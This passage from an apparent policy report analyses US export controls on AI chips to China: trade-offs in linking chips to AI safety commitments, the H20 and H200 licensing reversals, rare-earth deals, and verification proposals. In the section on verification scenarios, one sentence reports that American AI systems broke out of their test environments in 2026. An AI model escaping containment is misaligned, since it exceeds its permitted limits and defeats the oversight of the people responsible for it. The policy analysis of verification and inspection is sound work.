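In August 2023, four Republican members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo after Bloomberg reported that she might agree to a working group with China on chip controls (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2023). They objected to even a working group, writing that decisions about the controls "should be taken in Washington, not Beijing" (quoted in House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Chinese Working Group and Tougher Export Controls*, 2023). They asked her to make clear in public that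 China should expect more controls.

In Beijing that month, Raimondo and China's commerce minister set up an "information exchange" on export controls (McDonald, 2023, *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*). She said it was meant to make American enforcement more transparent and to reduce miscalculation and "unnecessary tension" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). But when Chinese leaders asked her the next day to reduce the controls, she refused. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," she told reporters (McDonald, 2023, *Gina Raimondo’s double message to China*).

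Even so, the week before, on the day news of Raimondo's trip came out, the Biden administration had removed 27 Chinese companies from a blacklist that limited their access to American technology. Two analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, whom McDonald quotes, thought this "may have helped grease the wheels" for her visit. If they were right, Washington made a small concession to improve relations while denying that such matters were negotiable.

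Trump's officials have been less willing to discuss the controls but more willing to loosen them. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). This was a surprise, because technology competition had seemed likely to be a priority, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. But Greer also called the controls "fluid". In remarks carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, he said they depend on the threats Washington sees, what is for sale elsewhere and "what the Chinese can already do". That is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Trump's decision to license the H200 but not Blackwell chips is similar, since it lets China buy chips that are one generation behind.

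Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick combined the same two positions in September. *Lutnick* (Lee, 2026) reports that he said easing the controls would not be on the agenda for the Washington summit. He also described Trump's earlier offer to sell China certain chips as an olive branch that the Chinese had declined, in effect admitting that access to chips can serve diplomacy. He did not mention Trump asking for anything in return.

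The refusal to link chips to AI safety has therefore been the most durable part of the policy. Biden's officials were willing to explain the controls to China, and Trump's were willing to loosen them, but neither administration has publicly offered to trade chips for safety commitments. There are four main arguments against such a trade, not all of which support the other two refusals.

### Military and cyber uses

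The most common argument is that China's armed forces and intelligence services will use the chips against the United States, and that no promise about AI safety can make up for this. According to Han, an American official told reporters before the Geneva talks that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and security work, often in ways that undermined "both US and allied national security". In an interview for *Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026), Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, compared chip sales to "selling rockets to the Soviet Union to win the moon race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a similar point about cyberattacks, saying that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in them.

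Civilian and military buyers are also hard to separate. Myre reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Either company could switch the same servers from online shopping to work for a military customer, and American officials would have trouble finding out.

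A safety commitment may do little about this danger. If China kept strictly to the understanding reached in Shenzhen that humans should take part in major military decisions, its military AI would be better supervised but no less capable. Some safety research could even make matters worse from the Pentagon's point of view, because commanders will use a system more if it reliably follows orders.

The argument is convincing against selling China enough of the best chips to train frontier models, but weaker against small sales. Many military tasks, such as analysing satellite images, probably need far fewer chips than frontier training does, and China can do much of that work with its own chips or with American ones it already has. The harm from a sale therefore depends on how much it adds to what China could do anyway.

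Safety commitments can sometimes offset a security risk. If Chinese developers agreed to test their models for hacking ability before releasing them, and American experts could check the results, the agreement would reduce the threat Bessent describes. Whether that would justify exporting a given number of chips is a matter of degree. The administration has also approved the export of hundreds of thousands of chips for other reasons, so it is badly placed to argue that the military risk rules out any exchange for safety.

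### Teaching Beijing to charge for talks

Another argument is that if Washington gave China chips in return for cooperation on AI safety, Beijing would learn to expect something in return for cooperating. It might then withhold steps it would otherwise have taken in its own interest, such as setting up a channel for incidents, and ask for more chips each time.

Beijing often uses dialogue as leverage. It broke off talks with Washington on military matters, climate and other issues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. McDonald reports that in June 2023 Xi received Secretary of State Antony Blinken but turned down his request to resume military contacts. In both cases Chinese leaders seem to have assumed that Washington wanted the talks more than they did.

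China has also cooperated on AI when Washington refused to bargain over the controls. On the day Raimondo rejected the request to reduce them, she had "good discussions" with Chinese officials about AI "guardrails and safety" and found "some receptivity", according to McDonald. Less than three months later, Biden and Xi endorsed expert talks at Woodside. The channel that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September 2026 came out of the same summit at which Greer excluded the controls from negotiation. In November, three days after BIS released the remote-access rule, Xi met Trump and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited by NDTV.

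These results are the best evidence for refusing linkage, because Washington gave up no chip controls to get any of them. But Washington was still offering something, since in 2026 China also had the trade truce to protect.

Another weakness of the incentive argument is that Beijing was suspending dialogues in 2022 without any bargain over chips to encourage it. The risk of rewarding such suspensions is greatest if Washington offers concessions in return for meetings, since a government can easily refuse to attend and then demand a concession for coming back. If Washington made concessions only for actions it could check, such as giving foreign experts access to a data centre, China would gain nothing by staying away. This could avoid most of the problem, although Beijing might still delay useful actions in the hope of winning concessions.

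### Legal grounds and allied support

The United States defends its chip controls to China and its trading partners as security measures. Sullivan said in 2023 that they were "premised on straightforward national security concerns", and that important allies had adopted their own restrictions "consistent with their own security concerns". In the same speech, he said he wanted the World Trade Organization to accommodate "legitimate national security interests". If Washington offered to drop a control in exchange for a diplomatic favour, China, which already accuses the United States of defining national security too broadly, could argue that security had only been a pretext.

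Allies might draw the same conclusion, and they bear some of the cost. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes lithography machines that Chinese chip factories want to buy. Congress is considering the Match Act, which would require allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to align more closely with American limits on such machines, according to The Korea Times. A Dutch minister who blocks those sales at Washington's request will want to be sure Washington won't later trade away its own restrictions for something that mainly benefits Americans.

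This is a good reason to consult allies before making an offer, but it does not show that every exchange would be illegitimate. A government that trades one security measure for another that protects it better can still be acting for security. Its claim to be doing so would be much weaker if it dropped a control in return for soybean purchases. Commitments that actually reduce the danger from advanced AI are closer to a security measure than to a commercial favour.

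The allied objection also applies more to chipmaking tools than to finished chips, because the tool controls depend heavily on what the Netherlands and Japan do, whereas the United States can license the leading AI chips on its own. If American officials wanted to avoid a quarrel with allies, they could limit an offer to chips.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The remaining argument should appeal most to people who worry about AI itself. Developers who are far ahead of their competitors can delay a model to test it and fix problems without falling behind. If American laboratories were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before the Chinese caught up. Chip controls help preserve that lead. Selling chips in return for safety promises could therefore be self-defeating, because it would shorten the time American developers have to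 try to make their systems safe.

Officials who defend the American lead in AI have not usually proposed giving up any of it to allow more caution. Bessent said in November that American labs needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Greer spoke of winning a race. Both were explaining why the United States should keep its lead, and neither proposed giving up any of it.

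This raises the objection that a lead can just as well be used for racing as for safety. The aim Sullivan set in 2022, to keep as large a lead as possible, makes racing more likely. A month of extra testing shortens the lead by a month, so a government with that aim has a reason to discourage the delay. To use the lead for safety, it would have to decide how large a lead is enough and accept a smaller one than it could have had.

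Competition among American companies is probably a bigger obstacle. A lab that is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only three weeks ahead of another lab in California, so it can delay by only three weeks before the other lab catches up. Export controls do not change this. The companies would need a common rule or an agreement to slow down together.

Defenders of the controls can reply that such an agreement would be much harder to reach if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones. Any American company that disliked the delay could then point to China, and the government would probably listen. This is a fair reply, because the controls make it easier to be cautious, even though they do not cause anyone to be.

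The strength of the argument depends on how long the safety work takes. If a few months of testing would be enough, a nine-month lead might cover it, and the United States would have little need for China's agreement. If the problems take years to solve, no plausible lead is long enough, and American developers would have to proceed with the work unfinished, let China overtake them, or reach an agreement under which both countries slow down. People who expect AI safety to be very difficult therefore have a stronger reason to consider a bargain over chips, though they may also have the most to fear from a Chinese laboratory with more computing power.

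### What Washington gets for its strongest instrument

Critics of the refusal to negotiate can say that a government that never bargains gets nothing for the most valuable thing it has to offer. If China's own chips improve, it will want American ones less, so the United States may hold back its best offer until China no longer wants it.

One reply is that the controls are useful without being traded, because they serve their original purpose while they are in force. Another is that there may be no hurry to trade them, since Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. But he was defending the administration's policy when he said so, and he mentioned in the same interview that China was ordering few H200s, which suggests that Beijing already values at least that chip less than Washington expected.

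Supporters of the refusal can also point to the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding, which the United States secured without conceding any chips. But both required little of China, so they show only that it will take undemanding steps on AI safety without receiving chips in return. Nobody knows whether China would take more demanding ones in exchange for chips, because Washington has never publicly offered that trade.

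The criticism is most damaging to an administration that refuses linkage and relaxes the controls anyway. The four lawmakers who wrote to Raimondo were at least consistent, since they wanted to keep both the controls and the advantage they protect. A negotiator who exchanged chips for inspections would give up part of that advantage but get something for safety. The Trump administration licensed H200s without asking for safety commitments, so it accepted some of the military risk that its own officials describe and gained nothing on AI safety. Its decision makes sense only if selling the chips is good for the United States whatever China does about safety, and Trump and Lutnick believe it is.

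## The case for selling chips, and the H20 and H200 reversals

If selling chips to China is good for the United States in itself, Washington does not need to ask for anything in return. Jensen Huang has argued for such sales for years, and the Trump administration has acted on much the same reasoning several times since 2025. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened personally in the decision. Ten days later, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggled chips and Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

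### How sales might keep China dependent

On an earnings call in 2025, Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him as saying on the same call that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". He also thinks Chinese companies will come to depend on American technology if they can buy it.

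Software is a large part of the reason. Most programmers have written their AI code for Nvidia's chips. Moving to Huawei's means adapting and retesting that code, so Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia often don't switch. Huawei then loses orders that would help pay for its next design and customers who would find faults in its current one. A ban forces these companies to switch, and once they have adapted their code, they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

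If this works, American chip companies earn more money to spend on research, and the United States keeps a hold over China's AI industry because it could cut off supplies in a crisis.

Huang accepts some limits on chip exports. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that the United States does best when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia has a financial interest in where those limits lie. Huang had pushed the administration to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, but it cleared the H200 instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

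David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, also favoured sales, but he soon doubted that China would buy the chips. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a Bloomberg headline reporting that Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy.

### What the critics reply

Sacks's remark points to the main weakness of the dependence argument, which assumes that Chinese companies are free to choose their suppliers. When Washington reversed itself on the H20 in 2025, the research firm Rhodium Group wrote that the hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology "does not comport with China's mission to shed itself of US dependencies". Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on the US, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips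 to China* (2026). If the Chinese government decides how many American chips its companies may buy, an American licence does not guarantee Nvidia its market share.

Defenders of sales can answer that allowing them at least makes Beijing choose between holding back its own companies, which need more computing power, and letting them buy American chips. Under an American ban, Chinese companies have to use domestic chips and can blame Washington for it. If Washington allows sales, Chinese officials will probably let some purchases through. This is a reasonable point, but some purchases would be much less than lasting dependence on American chips.

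The argument also covers only one of the two Chinese industries that chip sales affect. More Nvidia chips may hurt companies that design chips in China, but they help companies that train AI models there. According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that refusing to sell was the right strategy because sales would boost Chinese industry. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest too. Sales could be a mistake even if Huang is right about Huawei. People who expect decisive advances in AI within two or three years should care most about how much computing power Chinese laboratories have during those years, while people who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about a strong Huawei.

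Washington can also sell chips while withholding the machines that make them, as it does now. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June that controls on chipmaking tools were crucial to keeping America's technological edge. Those controls limit how many advanced chips China can produce, however much it wants to produce them. Huang's argument is about China's motivation, which was already strong after three years of American restrictions. A single permission to sell chips, which Washington might withdraw, was unlikely to change that.

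The H20 illustrates another difficulty with relying on China's dependence on American chips. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that risk is why Beijing wants its own chips. Each time Washington uses the leverage, it strengthens China's case for doing without American suppliers.

The dependence argument makes it harder to trade chips for AI safety commitments, because a government that believes selling chips is in its own interest cannot credibly threaten to withhold them. Chinese negotiators who took Huang's reasoning as American policy would expect to be offered the chips anyway, and would see little need to make safety commitments in return.

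### Chips and rare earths in 2025

The administration has never fully adopted or rejected Huang's view. It has restricted chips, allowed their sale and charged for them, while also restricting other things. The table lists the main decisions.

| Date | American decision | What the United States received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Nothing from China |
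| May 2025 | Restricts chip-design software and other goods | Leverage in the talks on rare earths |
| July 2025 | Lifts the software restrictions and promises H20 licences | Chinese exports of rare earths and magnets, at least for the software |
| August 2025 | Makes a revenue deal with Nvidia on China sales | 15% of that revenue, promised by Nvidia |
| October 2025 (Busan) | Agrees to suspend a rule on affiliates of Entity List firms | A pause in China's own export restrictions |
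| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 | A 25% fee |
| January 2026 | Opens H200-class chips to case-by-case licensing | The 25%, collected as a tariff, and conditions on supply and security |

The administration imposed the licence requirement on the H20 at the height of the trade war. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent that spring, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. China had also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, robots and weapons.

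Negotiators in Geneva agreed in May to postpone most of the new tariffs, but China then delayed export licences for rare earths. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the delay as a way to bring Washington back to the table, and says that shortages had begun to shut down American manufacturers. Washington responded with restrictions of its own. "We had held back some vital supplies from them," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that June, as reported in Fox Business' *Treasury secretary reveals 'peace deals' with China*.

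The two sides agreed on a framework in London on 11 June. Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg that China was "going to deliver rare earths to us" and that once it did, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). The same article, published by Fortune (2025), lists ethane, a raw material for plastics, and chip software among the goods that Washington had restricted. China's Commerce Ministry similarly said that it would review and approve eligible export applications and that "in turn" the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures", according to another article in Fortune (2025). Washington lifted the software restrictions early in July.

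Here the United States did trade export controls for a concession, and the deal was fairly easy to carry out. Washington could tell within weeks whether China was keeping its side by checking whether American factories were receiving magnets. But the software restrictions were only about a month old, and Lutnick called the American measures countermeasures, so in this report's terms they were bargaining chips from the start. The much older controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking tools stayed in force, so the deal is weak evidence of what Washington would want in exchange for those.

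In mid-July Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales because the US government had assured it of licences. Lutnick tied the decision to rare earths. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Americans had promised China renewed sales as part of "the magnets deal". He told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," a remark that PC Gamer repeated.

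A month earlier, Greer had told reporters that the United States had made no concessions on AI in London. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, which NTD took to refer to the talks in Geneva and London. Officials may have added the H20 to the deal after Greer spoke, or Greer may not have considered it a concession on AI to allow sales of a chip that Nvidia had sold freely until April.

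Huang may also simply have persuaded Trump. Rhodium Group notes that the two met at the White House on 10 July, a few days before the announcement, and says Nvidia went from being the main target of American technology controls to the main influence on them. If Huang did persuade Trump, Lutnick may have presented a commercial decision as part of a trade deal that was already complete. The Chinese ministry's June statement does not settle the matter, because it did not specify which measures the United States would lift.

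Even on Lutnick's account, each government was mostly giving back what it had recently taken away. Washington restored sales of a chip that China could buy in March 2025, and Beijing restored supplies of metals that American companies could also buy then. In the Busan truce in October, Washington likewise agreed to suspend a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed ones, and Beijing suspended its own restrictions, including new ones on rare earths. These deals show that China can get recent American controls removed by withholding something that American industry needs. They are weaker evidence that China could get older controls removed by offering something new, such as inspections of its AI laboratories.

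### A share of the revenue

In the chip decisions that followed, the administration asked for money. In August 2025 Huang agreed to give the government 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to Chinese customers, and that its American rival AMD could sell them the comparable MI325X, "in exchange for a 25% fee", in the words of a legal analysis on JD Supra.

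The American companies make both payments, though their Chinese customers may share the cost through higher prices. Beijing gives up nothing. Trump made his H200 decision after his summit with Xi in Busan and months of lobbying by Huang. Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, calls the result a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. But neither government has publicly named a Chinese concession, and Lutnick later described the offer as an olive branch, which suggests there was none.

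The administration gave domestic reasons for the policy. Trump said that it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came closer to Huang's argument. He said in a BIS press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". These benefits would come from the sales themselves, whatever China did about AI safety.

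The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such applications. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and can exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second with its memory. The TPP limit is more than four times the main threshold of 2023. It is high enough for the H200 and far too low for Blackwell chips. The exporter also has to meet conditions, of which the most important are:

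- Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number that American customers have received.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they leave.

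The first two conditions closely match Huang's principle that Americans should be served first and get more. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capability from exceeding America's. That aim permits very large sales to China as long as American purchases are larger.

The testing condition also makes it easier for the government to collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. The rule requires it to go there for testing, and the administration charges a 25 per cent tariff when it arrives. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration taxes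 the import instead. The rule keeps the presumption of refusal for chips shipped from other countries, so exporters cannot easily bypass the United States.

None of these conditions concerns the safety of the AI systems that Chinese companies build with the chips. BIS was already making licences depend on how Chinese buyers screened customers and secured their data centres, so it could also have asked them to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities. Chinese companies might have refused, on their own or because Beijing told them to, but the administration did not try to add such a condition.

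The same is true of the earlier decisions in the table. The United States lifted the software restrictions, and by Lutnick's account allowed H20 sales, in exchange for rare earths. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce and licensed the H200 in return for a share of the sales revenue. Neither government has announced a commitment on AI safety as part of any of these deals.

### Licences for 879,000 chips

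For most of 2026, outsiders could not tell how many AI chips the US had licensed for sale to China. On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law to publish the figures. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

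If all of these chips were H200s, they would add up to nearly 14 billion TPP. That is about 1,160 times the limit of 12 million TPP that BIS set in November for each data centre serving Chinese companies abroad. The approved chips would have been enough for several frontier training clusters if the buyers had received them and been able to pool them.

Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military, and together they account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and questioned whether the Commerce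 Department had seriously reviewed the applications. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which it said had added significant national security requirements.

Deliveries lagged behind approvals. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the published documents mark several of the largest orders, including those for Alibaba and Tencent, as "not shipped". By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

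Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full sale price, the US government would collect roughly $600 million, a small sum for a policy that officials had defended partly as a benefit to taxpayers.

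On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Beijing's limits on imports are one likely cause. Another is the scandal over Huang, which had made any sale to China embarrassing for Nvidia. CBS News quoted Dilin Wu of the broker Pepperstone as saying that the company was trying to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first". The timing fits the second explanation, though by then Beijing's restrictions would have left Nvidia with few sales to lose by halting shipments.

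### Trump's remarks on Blackwell

Two days later Trump raised the possibility of selling China a better chip. He told Fox News in Shenzhen that in two or three years he would say, "go ahead. You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else," according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. His term ends in January 2029, so he may not make that decision.

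His next remarks appeared to point the other way. On 21 November he told reporters that China could buy older chips but should not get Blackwell. On 29 November he called Blackwell technology something "which we want to protect", but added that two new Nvidia chips would soon make it obsolete (*'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'*, The Free Press Journal). Two days later he suggested he was not against selling Blackwell to China once newer chips arrived, according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026).

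These statements are more consistent than they seem. Trump wants to keep the best chip for the United States and its friends, then sell it to China once something better replaces it. Sullivan rejected this sliding scale in 2022. Trump has left the date open, and the difference between two or three years and "fairly soon" is large for a Chinese laboratory planning its next model.

The remarks also reduce what Washington could ask for in return for Blackwell. If China expects to get the chip in 2028 or 2029 anyway, an American offer to sell it in 2027 gives China only one or two years of earlier access. That could still be valuable, because AI develops quickly and a chip loses much of its value as newer ones appear, but it is worth less than access to a chip that China would otherwise never get.

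### What Beijing can infer

Chinese officials could take this record as evidence that Washington will trade away its controls, even though Greer says security controls are not negotiable. Washington lifted the software restrictions in exchange for rare earths, and it licensed H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds. On this reading, exchanging chips for safety commitments would extend an existing practice to a new purpose, and the main task would be to agree on terms.

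However, Washington has traded its concessions for things it wanted urgently. American factories were closing for lack of magnets in 2025. No similar pressure has made Trump need Chinese safety tests or inspections, and he has yet to ask for them in exchange for chips. Beijing may also have concluded that threats work better than offers. It got the software restrictions lifted by withholding rare earths, and it did not have to do anything helpful that it had not already been doing before April. If so, it would have little reason to offer safety commitments while it could still withhold magnets.

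One could equally conclude from this record that American policy is too unsteady to bargain over. Washington restricted H20 sales and allowed them again within about three months. It raised its share of the proceeds from 15 per cent for the H20 to 25 per cent for the H200. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access within days of a presidential summit, and the following week it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, while Trump was talking about eventually selling Blackwell chips. Congress may tighten the rules further. A Chinese official who recommended opening the country's AI laboratories to inspection in return for chips would have to explain what would happen if Washington reversed its policy again.

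Unsteadiness is a bigger problem for deals that take years to carry out. The exchange of software for rare earths worked despite bad relations because each side could deliver within weeks and stop if the other did not. Safety commitments usually have to last for years to be worth anything. China would have to keep testing its models or admitting inspectors long after the first chips arrived, and would want assurance that more would follow. Without that assurance, it would probably ask for most of the chips at the start, when the United States had seen the least evidence of good behaviour. The United States would then bear the risk, because it could not take back chips that Chinese companies had already installed.

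Rhodium Group asked in 2025 whether people would remember the H20 reversal as a "shallow transactional move" or a more enduring change in policy. By December 2026 there was some evidence for both. The administration had moved from the H20 to the H200 and was talking about Blackwell, so it was generally moving towards selling China older chips as new ones appeared. But the timing and terms depended on rare earths, Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's mood. Given this record, Beijing has good reason to think that waiting will bring it better chips, and much less reason to think that cooperating on AI safety will.

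## The case for exchanging chips for safety commitments

Washington has licensed chips for China in return for a share of the revenue and, by Lutnick's account, for rare earths, but never for anything related to AI safety. Some writers propose giving China access to chips if it takes specific steps that the United States can check, such as reporting accidents or testing models before release, and withdrawing that access if it stops.

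### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) set out an early and detailed plan in *Chips for Peace*, modeled on President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then led the world in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower used that lead to promise help with peaceful uses of the technology while trying to limit its dangers. His idea led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.

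O'Keefe's version has three commitments. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI at home, starting with tests for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a model. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for instance through cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. All members would also use export controls, limits on cloud computing, and security for model weights to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the best chips and models.

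O'Keefe would catch rule-breakers through inspections by an international body, members' reviews of one another, and the intelligence services of the most powerful members. Each state would write the common standards into its own law, because he thinks governments are far from ready to let an international regulator run their AI industries.

O'Keefe's plan has the United States and its democratic allies at its core. He did not write it as an offer to China, though he left open whether other kinds of government could join. But he warned that China's absence would seriously weaken the scheme if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. By then the other members would need China to join, but China would have less to lose by staying out because it could make good chips itself.

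He also saw a danger in rewarding members with computing power, because a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips. He wanted benefits that would help the recipient without endangering everyone else if it left, and said that designing them might be crucial to making the plan work.

### Proposals for a bargain with China

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had failed to satisfy an international AI agency's safeguards. China could, at least in principle, qualify to buy these chips by satisfying the safeguards.

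The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued for a direct trade. He supported the chip controls in 2023 but changed his mind after eight days in China in 2026, where people he met kept raising AI safety without prompting. He told The Wire China in May that if a deal with Beijing needed the "sweetener" of looser chip controls, "that would be a trade worth considering". In return, he would ask both governments to review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to bar developers from publishing the weights of the strongest ones. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

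Mallaby would not loosen the controls unilaterally, and he acknowledges how little he knows. He had about 30 conversations about AI on the trip, and the man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) would rely on pressure instead. They argue that China will not agree to slow its AI development if the agreement keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Mallaby's sweetener is similar to their threat, because China will make concessions to escape a restriction only if it believes Washington would otherwise keep it.

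Under all these plans, China would commit to behaving more safely, but it may want commitments from the United States too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds an extremely capable system while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China, fearing what comes next, threatens war. The two governments then agree that American development will go slowly, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so little computing power. China might also get the previous generation of American models. The scenario's details are far-fetched, but the AI systems that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 were American, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for inspections of American AI development.

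Either government could first test a chip offer in "Track Two" talks, the informal meetings of experts that run alongside official diplomacy, and later deny having made it. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that her side had used such meetings to float ideas for restoring military contacts before negotiating them officially. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of quiet Track Two work with the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

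But many people who want talks on AI safety dislike trading chips for safety commitments. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have the two countries exchange warnings and research on dangers that threaten both, without either giving up any legitimate security or technological interest. The Bloomberg column in The Korea Times is blunter, arguing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

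### Matching offers to requests

The United States could offer older chips, rented computing power, maintenance for chipmaking tools, or a promise not to add controls for a fixed period. It could ask China to warn it of serious AI incidents, share testing methods and results, protect model weights from theft, or limit the size of training runs. Any offer could go with any request, but a deal is most likely to last if each side can see whether the other is keeping it and both can withdraw about equally quickly. The table ranks four pairs by that standard, with the easiest first.

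| United States offers | China commits to | How they check | How they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chip controls for a fixed period | Warnings of serious AI incidents | BIS publishes its rules; Americans may notice an incident that China failed to report | Both can stop at once, at little cost |
| Rented computing | Shared testing methods and results | Chinese customers see whether the service works; American experts repeat the tests | Washington can end access quickly; China can stop sharing but can't take back old results |
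| Parts and engineers for chipmaking tools | Security for model weights | Chinese factories know whether the parts arrive; inspectors have to enter the laboratory | The tools wear out over months; China can expel inspectors in a day |
| Older chips | Limits on training | Buyers count the chips; inspectors may miss a hidden training run | Washington can't take the chips back; China can drop the limit overnight |

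A promise to add no new controls would also address Beijing's most recent complaint. The weakness of the first pair is that an accident in a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace outside it, so American officials would know only if China told them.

Shared testing has a better foundation than official relations suggest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Checking the results is also fairly easy as long as Chinese companies publish their models' weights, because American experts can download a model and run the tests themselves. If China accepted Mallaby's demand to stop publishing the strongest models, American experts could no longer check them this way. American negotiators might have to choose between the two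 requests, or ask for private access to those models.

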